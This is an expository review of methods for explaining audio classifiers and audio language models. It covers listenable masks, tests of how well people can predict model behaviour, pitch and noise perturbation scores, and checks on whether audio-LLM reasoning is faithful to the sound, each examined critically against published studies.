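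### Explanations people can hear

A method can explain a decision by playing the important part of a recording instead of describing it. *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household system that reports an alarm while a dog is barking and a baby is crying. Hearing the alarm without the other sounds would tell the owner more than seeing a highlighted spectrogram. The paper's method breaks recordings into recurring sound patterns, estimates how much each contributed to the classifier's decision, and plays the most important ones together.

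They add that such an explanation differs from a cleaned-up recording of the alarm. A noise-removal program should recover the whole sound, but a faithful explanation should contain only what the classifier used, which may be just part of it. The more faithful version may therefore sound worse.

Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, trained a network, called L-MAC, to produce explanations of this kind. It reads the classifier's internal activity and creates a mask M that keeps some cells of the spectrogram X and removes the rest. Training minimises

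λ_in × L(M ⊙ X) − λ_out × L((1 − M) ⊙ X) + R(M)

The loss L is high when the classifier gives a low probability to the class it originally predicted, ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication, the two λs are weights, and R favours small masks. The first term rewards keeping enough sound for the prediction, and the second rewards leaving nothing useful in the removed sound. These goals closely resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so good results on masking tests partly reflect training for them.

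Fifteen listeners rated the explanations of nine recordings from 0 to 100. The researchers showed them the predicted class, asked how well the explanation matched the corresponding part of the recording, and told them to consider audio quality too. Some versions of L-MAC had extra training that made the sound they kept more like the original. The table gives the ratings for five mixtures of two sounds, along with faithfulness scores from a larger test on similar mixtures.

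| Version | Mean rating | Kept sound gets the same class | Confidence lost with kept sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen to Interpret | 50.8 | 35% | 25.7% |
| L-MAC | 64.0 | 81% | 4.8% |
| L-MAC, extra training | 66.7 | 70% | 10.7% |
| L-MAC, extra training on selected recordings | 67.2 | 74% | 8.1% |

L-MAC beats Listen to Interpret on both faithfulness and listeners' ratings. Extra training raised L-MAC's ratings but lowered its faithfulness. Paissan and colleagues consider the loss slight, but after the first version of the training, the kept sound no longer produced the original class in a further 11% of recordings. The ratings rose by only about three points, which could be chance with 15 listeners and five recordings.

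The follow-up method in Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024), *LMAC-TD*, generates the waveform directly. The network that makes the mask receives a blend of two inputs:

α × (features from the classifier's activity) + (1 − α) × (features from the recording)

At α = 0, this network receives nothing from the classifier when it explains a recording, though it learned during training which sounds the classifier generally uses. Nineteen listeners still rated its explanations about as highly as L-MAC's, and on mixtures the classifier assigned the kept sound to the original class 82% of the time, compared with 81% for L-MAC. Neither score showed that the network had no information about what the classifier did with the recording. Blends that included the classifier's activity scored higher on both measures.

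Listeners in both studies gave a single rating for how well the sound matched the class and how good its quality was, so a high rating could reflect either. A program that isolated a dog's bark perfectly would get very high ratings regardless of which sounds the classifier had used. These classifiers identify environmental sounds, and the conflict between faithfulness and plausibility would be sharper for speech. If a model relies mainly on the first vowel of "bedroom", as Gatto's results suggest, a faithful explanation would play only part of the word, and listeners would probably prefer to hear all of it.

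### Predicting what the model will do

A person can find an explanation convincing and still not know how the model will behave. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tests whether people can predict a model's output, using two methods. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered input.

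Lugosch and colleagues described a speech model that mistakes "bathroom" for the bedroom. Their example shows why asking people to predict a model's output differs from asking them to rate an explanation's plausibility. Suppose an explanation gives the spoken word "bedroom" nearly all the credit for the output *bedroom*. People will find this convincing and may conclude that the model understands the word. If asked what the model will do with "bathroom", they will probably predict *washroom* and be wrong. An explanation that showed the model matching sounds might seem stranger, but it would lead more people to the right answer.

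*Evaluating Explainable AI* collected over 2,100 responses about models for text and tabular data. LIME helped people predict the model's output on tabular data, but on text no method clearly helped them predict it both for a given input and for an altered version of that input. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them with altered inputs. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people could edit texts and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed. The explanations still did not help them predict the model's output, and they did only slightly better than guessing.

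These tests need controls. If a model is usually right, people can predict its output by solving the task themselves. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an image experiment in which the classifier was right exactly half the time, so knowing the true answer gave no advantage. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) gives one group of participants uninformative explanations during training, then tests everyone on new images without any explanation. That group's results show whether just having something to look at improves performance.

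*Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021) describes a related test on emotional speech. Of the 175 people recruited online, 14 were excluded because they never played a clip. Participants had to name the emotion in recordings of actors speaking two neutral sentences, such as "dogs are sitting by the door", so the words did not reveal the emotion. They did not see the model's prediction in the main test. Different groups received no explanation, highlighted moments, recordings of the same actor speaking the words with other emotions, those recordings plus a comparison of vocal cues such as loudness, or all of these explanations together.

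Only the recordings with the comparison of cues clearly improved people's answers (p = 0.0007). Neither highlighting nor the full combination helped, although participants rated every kind of explanation as more helpful than none (only marginally so for highlighting). One participant praised the highlighting for showing which part mattered most, and then chose the wrong emotion. Another, in a smaller preliminary study, wrongly thought that the coloured bar tracked changes in tone.

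The model was right about every clip in this study, so people could succeed by recognising the emotion without learning anything about the model. The result shows that some explanations helped with the task, but not that people understood how the model worked.

Another practical test is whether an explanation helps people catch a model's mistakes. Two studies of speech recognition tested confidence scores, which indicate how likely the recogniser is to be wrong but not why. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) asked 36 people to correct transcripts while listening to the recordings once. Participants removed 47% of the errors without highlighting, 48% when the interface underlined about 4% of words as doubtful, and 45% when it underlined many more. These differences were not significant.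 Across nine recognisers, roughly half of the words flagged using confidence scores were correct, and about half of the errors were not flagged.

Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, had more success with sound. Forty-eight people dictated sentences, heard a synthetic voice read back the transcripts, and judged whether they contained errors. They were right 85% of the time when the voice slowed down only for doubtful transcripts, and 76% of the time when it was always slow. The advantage of selective slowing over normal speed (80%) was not significant. Yet fewer participants found errors easy to identify with selective slowing (86%) than in the other conditions (92% to 94%). That difference was not significant either, but someone choosing by these ratings would have had no reason to pick the version that led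 to the most accurate judgments.

Testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behavior comes closer to measuring faithfulness than asking them to rate its plausibility, because an explanation must contain some true information about the model to improve predictions on well-chosen examples. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that success at prediction can be treated as a special case of faithfulness, but uses it to measure usefulness. Treating it as usefulness is safer, because people may misread or ignore a faithful explanation.

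### The case for plausibility

Even a faithful explanation is useless to a reader who can't understand it. Someone who wanted to know why a voice command turned on the heating in the wrong room would learn nothing from 48,000 scores for single audio samples, even if every score were accurate. Researchers have to turn the scores into words, sounds or pictures that people can follow, and they need to ask people whether they have succeeded.

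People also ignore explanations they do not believe. In the study of emotional speech, one participant lost confidence because the moments highlighted for fear did not match the voice, and others said they trusted their own ears. A faithful explanation cannot correct a user's mistake if the user dismisses it. Low ratings also help developers, because an implausible explanation means that either the model or the explanation is worth checking.

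Trust can also come from how an explanation is presented. The survey *Explainable AI* (2021) describes an experiment in which an animated character presented LIME pictures of a speech recogniser's decisions. People trusted the system more when they could see the character than when they only read text or heard a voice, although seeing the character didn't make the explanations more accurate.

Jacovi and Goldberg, who object to pursuing plausibility, argue that users who understand the steps behind a decision can judge for themselves whether those steps were sensible. This answers part of the case for plausibility, because someone can understand that an emotion model relies on the sound of a fan and still strongly disapprove of it.

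Pastor and colleagues' definition requires an explanation to be both clear and what a person would have thought of, so a clear explanation of a strange model and a muddled explanation of a sensible one could both receive a 2 out of 4. To distinguish them, researchers could first ask people what the model relied on according to the explanation, which has a right answer, and then ask whether that seems a good reason. The explanation of the fan would score well on the first question and badly on the second, as a faithful explanation of a bad model should.

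## Explaining tone, pitch and background noise

Fucci and colleagues show how much meaning pauses and melody can carry with two sentences that use the same words: "You got the joke right" is a statement, and "You got the joke, right?" is a question. If a model can distinguish them, a word score might show that "right" mattered, but not whether the model used the word itself, the pause before it or the rise in pitch. In emotion recognition, where tone of voice can matter more than any word, word scores did noticeably worse on sufficiency than they did for spoken commands.

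Pastor and colleagues therefore added scores for what they call paralinguistic features: pitch, speaking rate, background noise and reverberation (the echo a room adds to a sound).

### Scores from altered copies

A method can silence a word, but it can't give a voice no pitch. Pastor and colleagues instead make several copies of a recording, change one property by a different amount in each copy, and average the fall in the predicted class's probability:

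r(x, p) = (1/t) × Σ [f(y=k | x) − f(y=k | x̃)]

Here p is the property, x̃ is an altered copy, and t is the number of copies. The score lies between −1 and 1, and its sign has the same meaning as for a word score. The copies cover these ranges:

- **Pitch:** ten copies raise it by 0.5 to 5 semitones and ten lower it by the same amounts. (A semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys.)
- **Speaking rate:** nine faster copies last 55% to 95% as long as the original, and nine slower ones last 105% to 145% as long.
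- **Noise:** eleven copies contain white noise. The ratio of speech to noise runs from 40 decibels, where the speech is 10,000 times as powerful, down to 0.1, where the two are about equal.
- **Reverberation:** five copies simulate rooms between 3 and 7 metres in width, depth and height.

Pitch and speaking rate get separate scores for each direction. Pastor and colleagues report these averages for the test commands in Fluent Speech Commands:

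| Change to the recording | Action | Object | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Reverberation | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Faster | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Lower pitch | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Slower | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Higher pitch | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Noise affects the predictions most and pitch affects them little, as one would hope for commands. But the scores depend on the ranges tested as well as on the model. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", the predicted object changed only once the noise reached 1 decibel. Three of the eleven copies are that noisy, and 3/11 is 0.27, close to the reported score of 0.29. More copies with light noise would have lowered the score without any change to the model. The action's scores of 0.37 for noise and 0.12 for lower pitch therefore don't show that noise matters three times as much.

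### How "It's really romantic" stopped sounding happy

The most striking result comes from the laughing actor in IEMOCAP who says "It's really romantic". The emotion model gave *happy* a probability of 0.95, and the word scores explained little of it. The paralinguistic scores are much larger:

| Faster | Slower | Lower pitch | Higher pitch | Reverberation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

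Lowering the pitch by half a semitone cut the probability from 0.95 to 0.329. Lowering it by five semitones cut the probability to 0.017, and the model's answer became *neutral*. Pastor and colleagues conclude that the model is highly sensitive to lower pitch in this recording.

Lowering a voice by half a semitone reduces its pitch by less than 3%, for example from 200 Hz to about 194 Hz. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, Li, Dong and Vesal (2026) shifted voices by a whole semitone to approximate one standard deviation of the variation in a speaker's pitch between recordings. If a model actually detected happiness from such small differences, its answer would often change from one sentence to the next.

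The model may instead have reacted to side effects of the processing. Torchaudio, the software library that Pastor and colleagues used, shifts pitch by stretching a recording in time and then resampling it to its original length. This multiplies all frequencies by the same factor, so the resonances of the vocal tract drop along with the pitch, as if the speaker were slightly larger. The stretching can also smear brief sounds, such as bursts of laughter. Pastor and colleagues say they plan to study how the choice of technique and software affects these scores.

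Lowering the pitch hurt the prediction about three times as much as raising it (0.82 against 0.26). If the model had reacted only to the audio being processed, the two changes should have had similar effects, so direction probably matters, as it would if the model associated high voices with happiness. However, that association doesn't explain why raising the pitch hurt the prediction at all.

The sizes of the drops suggest a side effect. Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, so log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), give a fairer comparison. These fell from 2.94 to −0.71 with the first half semitone, and then to −4.06 over the next four and a half. The first step caused just over half of the total fall, but would have caused only a tenth if the model had responded in proportion to pitch. The model may have a sharp threshold there, but any side effect that appears as soon as the software alters a recording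 would produce the same pattern.

Pastor and colleagues also averaged the effects over 50 recordings classified as happy and 50 classified as sad. Pitch mattered for the happy ones but made little difference to the sad ones, so the processing does not ruin every prediction. The difference could still be a side effect of the processing, because making voices sound duller would make *happy* less likely without making *sad* less likely.

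### Comparing the result with unchanged but processed audio

A better control is to run the recording through the same software without changing the pitch. Li and colleagues used this kind of control in their study of pain. They recorded people reading neutral sentences, sometimes with a hand in ice-cold water, and trained a small classifier to detect pain from the early layers of an audio language model. Then they altered one property of each test recording by roughly one standard deviation in each direction, and compared the results with copies run through the same software with that property unchanged.

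The directional effect in the table is the change in the classifier's pain score per standard deviation of the property. The shared change is the part that occurs whether the property goes up or down. Both are in standard deviations of the pain score. The last column gives the share of predictions that changed when the property went up and when it went down.

| Property | Directional effect | Shared change | Changed predictions |
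|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency energy | 0.62 | 0.05 | 22% / 18% |
| Length of pauses | −0.68 | 0.07 | 31% / 24% |
| Average pitch | 0.19 | −0.20 | 11% / 18% |
| Loudness | 0.13 | −0.03 | 3% / 4% |
| Speaking rate | −0.14 | 0.57 | 22% / 26% |

Li and colleagues judged the effect of average pitch credible, but they attributed the effect of speaking rate to the audio processing, because the classifier tended to rate both faster and slower copies as more like pain. Even for pitch, the change common to higher- and lower-pitched copies was as large as the effect that depended on the direction of the shift.

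The same split applies roughly to "It's really romantic". The shared drop is the average of 0.82 and 0.26, which is 0.54, and the directional part is half the difference between them, which is 0.28. By this estimate, most of the drop came from changing the pitch, regardless of direction. The estimate is crude because the probability started at 0.95 and could hardly rise, so any benefit from a higher pitch would barely show.

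Another example from Pastor and colleagues looks even more like a side effect. The model correctly classified "What am I gonna do, huh?" as sad, and speeding up the speech scored 0.97 while slowing it down scored 0.81. Pastor and colleagues find this plausible because speaking rate is important in expressing sadness. But sad speech tends to be slow, so slowing it down should have made it sound sadder, and instead it nearly eliminated the prediction.

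### Sensitivity without reliance

Even if the processing had no side effects, a high score would show only that the model is *sensitive* to the property, meaning that its output changes when the property changes. It would not show that the model *relied* on the property's original value to produce its output, which is what faithfulness concerns.

Reverberation scored 0.94 for the happy sentence and 0.98 for the sad one, almost all of the original probability in both cases. Anyone who read the highest score as the reason for the prediction would conclude that the model used the lack of echo as evidence of happiness in one sentence and of sadness in the other. It is more likely that the model performs poorly on speech with echo and that the simulated rooms hid whatever features it had used.

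Noise can hide words in the same way. Adding noise to the heating command scored 0.60 for *bedroom*, most likely because it drowned out the word "bedroom". Speeding up the command scored 0.19 for *increase*, and Pastor and colleagues suspect that this made the opening words hard to understand. Both scores are useful for judging the model's robustness, but the model may have relied only on the words.

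A model can also rely on a property without responding to the changes tested. Shifting a whole recording by two semitones leaves the melody intact, so a model that follows rises and falls in pitch may not react. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) reports that three general speech models responded more to changes in the pitch or loudness of particular words than to the same changes across a whole utterance. These models probably lose much of the overall loudness when they normalise their inputs. A fourth model, emotion2vec, showed the opposite pattern, so the right test depends on the model.

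Pastor and colleagues add noise but never remove it. If an emotion model relied on the hum of a fan, adding white noise to an already noisy recording might change its prediction little. Removing the hum would be a more direct test.

Changing one property usually changes others. When Li and colleagues lengthened the pauses, the target measure changed by 0.77 standard deviations, but a measure of the sound spectrum changed by 4.12. They reported such shifts but did not use them to exclude any alterations. A score labelled "pauses" may therefore depend substantially on other properties.

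### What an average can hide

Positive and negative effects cancel when researchers average them. If five copies lower a probability by 0.4 and five others raise it by 0.4, the score is zero, the same as for a model that ignores the property. Scoring higher and lower pitch separately prevents some of this cancellation, but the effect can still change sign within one direction, since a slightly higher voice might sound happier and a much higher one frightened.

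Effects can also cancel out between recordings. Raising the pitch might make *happy* more probable for speakers with deep voices and less probable for speakers with high ones. The near-zero pitch effect across the 50 sad recordings could hide such differences. In "What am I gonna do, huh?", raising the pitch by five semitones lowered the probability of *sad* from 0.98 to 0.60.

An average can hide effects on individual recordings. In the pain study, changing the speaking rate had no clear directional effect, yet it changed about a quarter of the classifier's predictions. Pastor and colleagues partly address this problem with heatmaps that show the effect of individual copies. For whole datasets, researchers could also report the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, and the share of recordings that received a new label.

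### Why the usual faithfulness tests do not fit

Pastor and colleagues did not test the faithfulness or plausibility of their paralinguistic scores. They say they focused on words because established measures exist for them, and they leave new methods for paralinguistic scores to future work.

Comprehensiveness requires removing what an explanation ranks highest, but it is unclear what removing pitch would mean. In *The Role of Prosodic and Lexical Cues in Turn-Taking*, O'Connor Russell, Charuau and Harte (2026) came close to removing it with a vocoder. They studied a model that predicts when a speaker is about to hand over the conversation. In one version of the test recordings, they held pitch and loudness at their averages but kept the words intelligible. In another, they kept the pitch and loudness but replaced the rest of the voice with noise, which made the words unintelligible.

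These versions resemble tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On one of the two measures, accuracy fell from 85% to 68% without variation in pitch and loudness, and to 60% when little except that variation remained. Guessing would score 50%. The larger drop without words suggests that they matter more to the model. But when O'Connor Russell and colleagues trained new models on each kind of altered speech, accuracy was higher without words (78%) than with flat speech (74%). Some of the original drop must therefore have occurred because the altered speech was unfamiliar to the model. As with any retraining, the second set of results applies to the new models, not the original.

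Flattening the pitch removes only its variation. The voice keeps its average pitch, and a monotone may itself sound sad. *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (2022) describes replacing the original voice altogether, by transcribing emotional recordings and having a synthetic voice read the transcripts neutrally. A model that still recognises the emotion must be using the words. However, the test can't separate the effect of pitch from that of speaking rate, and the automatic transcripts had a word error rate of 34.7%, so the synthetic voice often read the wrong words.

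Localisation tests don't help much either, because pitch and tone are present throughout the recording. Shen and colleagues found no consistently reliable explanations for speaker and gender classification, where the cues are similarly spread out.

### Why plausibility is hard to judge

Most people would agree that "bedroom" should matter for the label *bedroom*, but they agree much less about emotion. Before receiving any help, participants in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* correctly identified the acted emotion from eight options 49.9% of the time on average. They also varied in how well they could compare vocal cues between recordings, with pauses and pitch variation among the hardest to judge. Someone who hears fear in a recording will probably reject a good explanation of why the model predicted surprise.

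Researchers' expectations differ too. *Beyond saliency* lists high pitch as a sign of anger, based on earlier research on vocal emotion. *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* (Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das, 2025) associates anger with low pitch. An explanation that attributed anger to high pitch would therefore look plausible by the first standard but not the second.

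### Linking highlighted regions to expert cues

*Beyond saliency* tries to make heatmaps of emotional speech more informative by measuring the sound they highlight. It trains a classifier on acted speech and explains it with two attribution methods, one that masks patches of the spectrogram and one that passes relevance back through the network. For each recording, it takes the five 0.15-second stretches with the highest total attribution scores. It then measures six cues in those stretches, including loudness, pitch and breathiness, and compares the results with what experts associate with each emotion.

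In correctly classified recordings, the stretches highlighted by the second method averaged 2.03 sones (a unit of perceived loudness) for anger and 0.19 for sadness. This fits expert opinion, but angry recordings are louder anyway. The highlighted stretches were louder than the full recordings by 0.43 sones for anger and 0.03 for sadness, which implies that the full recordings averaged about 1.60 and 0.16. Nearly four fifths of the loudness difference between anger and sadness was therefore already present in the full recordings, without any explanation method.

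Comparing highlighted stretches with the full recording is a fairer test, and its results were mixed. For anger, three of the six cues differed in the expected direction, two (including pitch) differed in the opposite direction, and one did not differ.

The study presents this comparison as a check on faithfulness, but it tests plausibility, using published expertise instead of a panel of listeners. It shows whether the highlighted sound has the properties that experts expect, not whether the classifier used them. The researchers also compared the highlighted stretches with random ones of the same length, which controls for the general character of each recording but still doesn't show what the classifier relied on. They could have tested that by masking the highlighted stretches, then the random ones, and comparing the effects on the classifier's output.

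Expert cues can be especially misleading if the model has learned the habits of particular actors. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested seven emotion models on three datasets, first with the same speakers in training and testing and then with new speakers. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. Some of the models had also trained on altered copies of the recordings, which may account for part of the gap. One of the two datasets in *Beyond saliency* contains recordings of only two actresses, and the classifier scored 99% on it. It may have learned how those two women perform anger. If so, a match with expert cues would be weak evidence of how it handles other voices.

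### Explaining emotions by frequency

Hjuler and colleagues adapted LIME to emotion recognition by masking frequency bands instead of words. Their method, EmoLIME, divides the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz into eight equal bands, removes random combinations of them, and fits LIME's usual linear model to the results. They used it on two types of classifier, one built on hand-designed acoustic measurements and the other on wav2vec 2.0. They trained each type separately on three datasets, one German and two English, and explained ten correctly classified recordings per emotion.

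They then tested whether two sets of explanations could have come from the same distribution. They found no significant difference in 8 of 12 comparisons between different types of classifier on the same dataset, and in 9 of 24 comparisons between classifiers of the same type on different datasets. They conclude that EmoLIME is more robust across models than across datasets.

This tests consistency, not faithfulness or plausibility. With only ten recordings on each side, a comparison could easily miss a real difference, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that explanations agree. The changes across datasets may not be a weakness of EmoLIME, because each dataset had its own trained classifiers. The "same model" was therefore two models trained on different actors, and faithful explanations of them could well differ. Running one trained classifier on all three datasets would separate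 the effect of new recordings from the effect of new training.

Hjuler and colleagues also say that their explanations match human intuition, which is an informal judgement of plausibility. They describe the upper bands as high-pitched sounds and expect them to matter for happiness. But they also note that the pitch of men's and women's voices usually lies between about 90 and 255 Hz. That range is entirely within the lowest band, while the upper bands contain overtones and the hiss of consonants. An explanation that highlights the upper bands might be faithful, but it would not show that the model was responding to a high-pitched voice.

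## When an audio language model explains itself in words

An audio language model can explain an answer in ordinary sentences. When asked how a speaker feels, it might write that the voice is low and slow and that the speaker is therefore sad. Anyone can read such an explanation, and it can describe tone or background noise as easily as words. But the model also writes its explanation by predicting likely text, so it can fluently describe a voice that had no effect on its answer.

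Most of these explanations are chains of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning is faithful only if the sound shapes it and it shapes the answer. Either condition can fail while the other holds. A model could describe a low, slow voice that isn't in the recording and base its answer on that description. Or it could describe the voice correctly but have already chosen its answer from the wording of the question. The sound can also affect the answer directly, because the model still has access to the recording while it writes the answer.

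### Altering the recording

*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, by Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), tests both links in Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. To test the link from sound to reasoning, the researchers altered recordings and had another language model, Mistral Small, rate how similar the new reasoning was to the original, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning). The questions came from SAKURA, which covers animal sounds and speakers' language, gender and emotion, and from MMAU and MMAR, two broader benchmarks of 1,000 questions each.

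The most revealing alteration was complete silence:

| Questions | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 3.01 | 2.35 |
| Language | 2.63 | 2.40 |
| Gender | 2.87 | 2.95 |
| Emotion | 3.10 | 2.64 |
| MMAR | 3.19 | 2.81 |
| MMAU | 3.65 | 3.39 |

When all the audio is masked, a model's response should indicate that there is no sound, and its reasoning should differ sharply from the original. Qwen2.5-Omni's responses often indicated this, but Audio Flamingo 3's often described sounds that were not there. On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3's reasoning still scored 3.65 for similarity to the original, compared with 4.41 when only a fifth of the audio was masked. Mousavi and colleagues consider Qwen2.5-Omni the better grounded of the two, but its MMAU score of 3.39 was not much lower, and its score on gender was slightly higher.

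White noise had a similar effect. Both models' accuracy and consistency fell steeply only once the noise was as powerful as the original sound. With noise 100 times as powerful as the sound, Audio Flamingo 3's reasoning on MMAU still scored 3.57.

The researchers also added a synthetic voice that repeated a wrong answer, at or below the volume of the original sound. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on animal sounds fell from about 75% to about 25%. They conclude that the models may rely more on language than on other sounds. That seems right, but a model that follows the added voice is still using the audio. If it wrongly answers "dog", its explanation is faithful if it writes that a speaker named a dog, but not if it writes that it heard barking. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires checking whether the reasoning mentions the voice.

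Newer models also tend to rely more on words than on sound. *DEAF* (2026) tests models, including Qwen3-Omni, on recordings in which the words contradict the sound. When the conflict was only in the audio, most models scored between 39.6% and 47.1% on a measure of robustness for speaker traits such as gender and age, but none scored above 25% for emotion or background sound. Human listeners could still identify the acoustic cues.

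Telling a model to attend to the sound does not reliably help. *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026) compares a neutral prompt with one that stresses acoustic evidence and one that warns of a conflict. On questions about moving sounds, accuracy was 33.2%, 32.9% and 33.6%, respectively. In some cases, prompts made a model follow misleading speech less often without improving its answers about the sound.

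### What counts as similar reasoning

The score of 3.65 is hard to interpret because Mousavi and colleagues report no score for unrelated recordings. Two pieces of reasoning about the same multiple-choice question will discuss the same options, and often reject the same unlikely ones, whatever the model heard. A judge whose lowest score means "contradictory" might reasonably give such a pair a 3. Scoring the model's reasoning about a different recording with the same question would show how much of the similarity comes from the question alone.

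The judge also reads only text, so it can check whether the two accounts agree but not whether either is true of the recording. If the model's original reasoning already contained invented sounds, the model could invent the same sounds when given silence, and the score would be high. That score would correctly suggest that the reasoning did not depend on the sound, but the model was already inventing sounds before anyone altered the audio.

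### Questions that need no listening

Some benchmark questions can be answered without the recording. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question asking for the source of "the moo sound". They tested eight models on three benchmarks without the audio, leaving it out rather than replacing it with silence because silence can itself affect a model's output. On average, the models kept 60% to 72% of the scores they got with audio, depending on the benchmark.

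Those percentages include lucky guesses. With four options, guessing alone scores 25%, so a model that scores 50% with audio would keep half its score by guessing. After subtracting the chance level from both scores, the models kept a smaller share of their accuracy, 29% to 45% on average, which is still a lot for a test of listening.

The table applies this correction to the two models that Mousavi and colleagues studied. The last column repeats their similarity scores for silence.

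| Model and benchmark | Accuracy with audio | Accuracy without audio | Above-chance accuracy kept | Similarity under silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 75.0% | 60.9% | 72% | 3.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU | 74.8% | 48.7% | 48% | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAR | 63.9% | 41.3% | 42% | 2.81 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAR | 58.8% | 33.1% | 24% | 3.19 |

For each model, reasoning changed less on the benchmark where the model needed the audio less. Four results from two studies with different prompts can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that some of the 3.65 comes from questions Audio Flamingo 3 could answer from the text. On those questions, reasoning that works through the options may fairly describe how the model reached its answer, but it becomes unfaithful when the model adds that it heard a cow.

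Researchers could therefore learn more by testing only questions that a model gets right with the audio and wrong without it. Foo and colleagues found that these made up 22% to 30% of the benchmarks. They report that about 96% of them could be answered from at least one fragment of the recording, and conclude that few require the whole clip. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that guessed at random among four options would answer correctly on at least one of five fragments 76% of the time.

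Another remedy is to write questions whose text contains fewer clues to the answers. *AUDITA* (2026) uses open-ended audio trivia, on which models' accuracy was practically zero without the recording and 8.86% with it. When the models received answer options but no audio, they scored 1.29%. Guessing among a handful of options would have scored far higher, so the models probably declined to answer many questions. A near-zero score without audio may therefore partly reflect unanswered questions, and does not prove that the text contains no clues.

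### Editing the reasoning

To test the link from reasoning to answer, Mousavi and colleagues changed the written reasoning and asked for a new answer. They used four edits that other researchers had developed for text models:

- **Truncation** removes more and more of the reasoning from the end. If the answer stays the same, the model may have decided early and written the rest as a justification.
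- **Inserted mistakes** put an error into the reasoning and have the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its own reasoning.
- **Filler** replaces words with meaningless text of the same length. If the answer stays the same, the model may have benefited from the extra computation and not from the content.
- **Paraphrase** keeps the meaning but changes the wording. If the answer changes, the wording may have carried information that people could not see.

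Paraphrasing the reasoning almost never changed the answer, and the other edits changed it more often as they became more extensive. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is generally faithful to the answer but often poorly grounded in the audio, which they call a multimodal disconnect.

The edits show that the models can follow written reasoning, but not that they needed the original reasoning. Suppose a model hears a dog and would answer "dog" immediately. It writes that it hears barking, and a researcher changes "barking" to "meowing". If the model now answers "cat", the edited text clearly influenced it, but its first answer could have come straight from the sound. Peng and Nuchged's experiment with intonation had the same problem, since intervening on internal information made it affect answers that it had not affected before.

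Truncation comes closest to testing whether a model needs its reasoning, because removing all of it shows what the model would have answered without it. But a model whose reasoning is cut off partway may also be responding to an unusual input. Letting the model answer directly from the start would be a cleaner test. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni was right on MMAU 68.6% of the time when it answered directly and 65.2% when it reasoned first. Its reasoning was therefore not needed for most of its correct answers.

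Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In an example from *SonicBench* (2026), a model compared the reverberation in two recordings and chose correctly when it answered directly. With its reasoning mode on, it wrote an orderly argument based on invented acoustic details and followed that argument to the wrong recording.

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's answer stays the same despite altered reasoning. In *Beyond Accuracy: ARIA-Rubrics*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave nine models false or meaningless reasoning together with the recording. The answers of R1-AQA and Qwen2-Audio did not depend on this text, and the study calls their reasoning decoration. GPT-4o-audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni resisted misleading text by going back to the audio, which the study counts as genuine reasoning. Mousavi and colleagues would count an unchanged answer against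 a model in either case. Going back to the audio is better for a user who wants a correct answer, but it also shows that a model can answer without relying on the written reasoning.

Testing for that bypass would require changing the audio while keeping the reasoning fixed. A researcher could let the model write its reasoning about one recording, then replace the recording with silence before asking for the answer. If the answer changed, the model must have been either using something in the sound that the reasoning did not include or reacting to the silence. Replacing the recording with several different ones would help to distinguish these two causes.

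### Reasons for pronunciation grades

Reasons written after an answer raise a different problem. The pronunciation grader that produced the comment about "TROOPS" comes from *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* by Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026). It assesses English sentences read aloud by native speakers of Mandarin. It grades the whole sentence for accuracy, fluency and prosody, then grades the accuracy of each word and phoneme, and finally writes a short rationale. Because the rationale comes after the grades, it cannot have produced them.

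The researchers measured plausibility by checking whether each rationale's tone matched the grade for sentence accuracy. When the model's own grade was negative, 88.1% of the rationales were negative and the rest were neutral. When the human grade was negative, only 44.5% of the rationales were negative, while 47.4% were neutral and 8.0% were positive. A learner with poor pronunciation would therefore often get feedback that was too positive.

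The drop from 88.1% to 44.5% has two possible causes. The model may have graded a poor recording too generously and then written a rationale to match, so that the rationale accurately reflects a wrong grade. Or it may have given a low grade and softened the comment. The first is probably more common, because rationales rarely conflicted with the model's own grades. These figures exclude 559 of the 2,500 test recordings because the researchers had no usable rationale or tone label for them.

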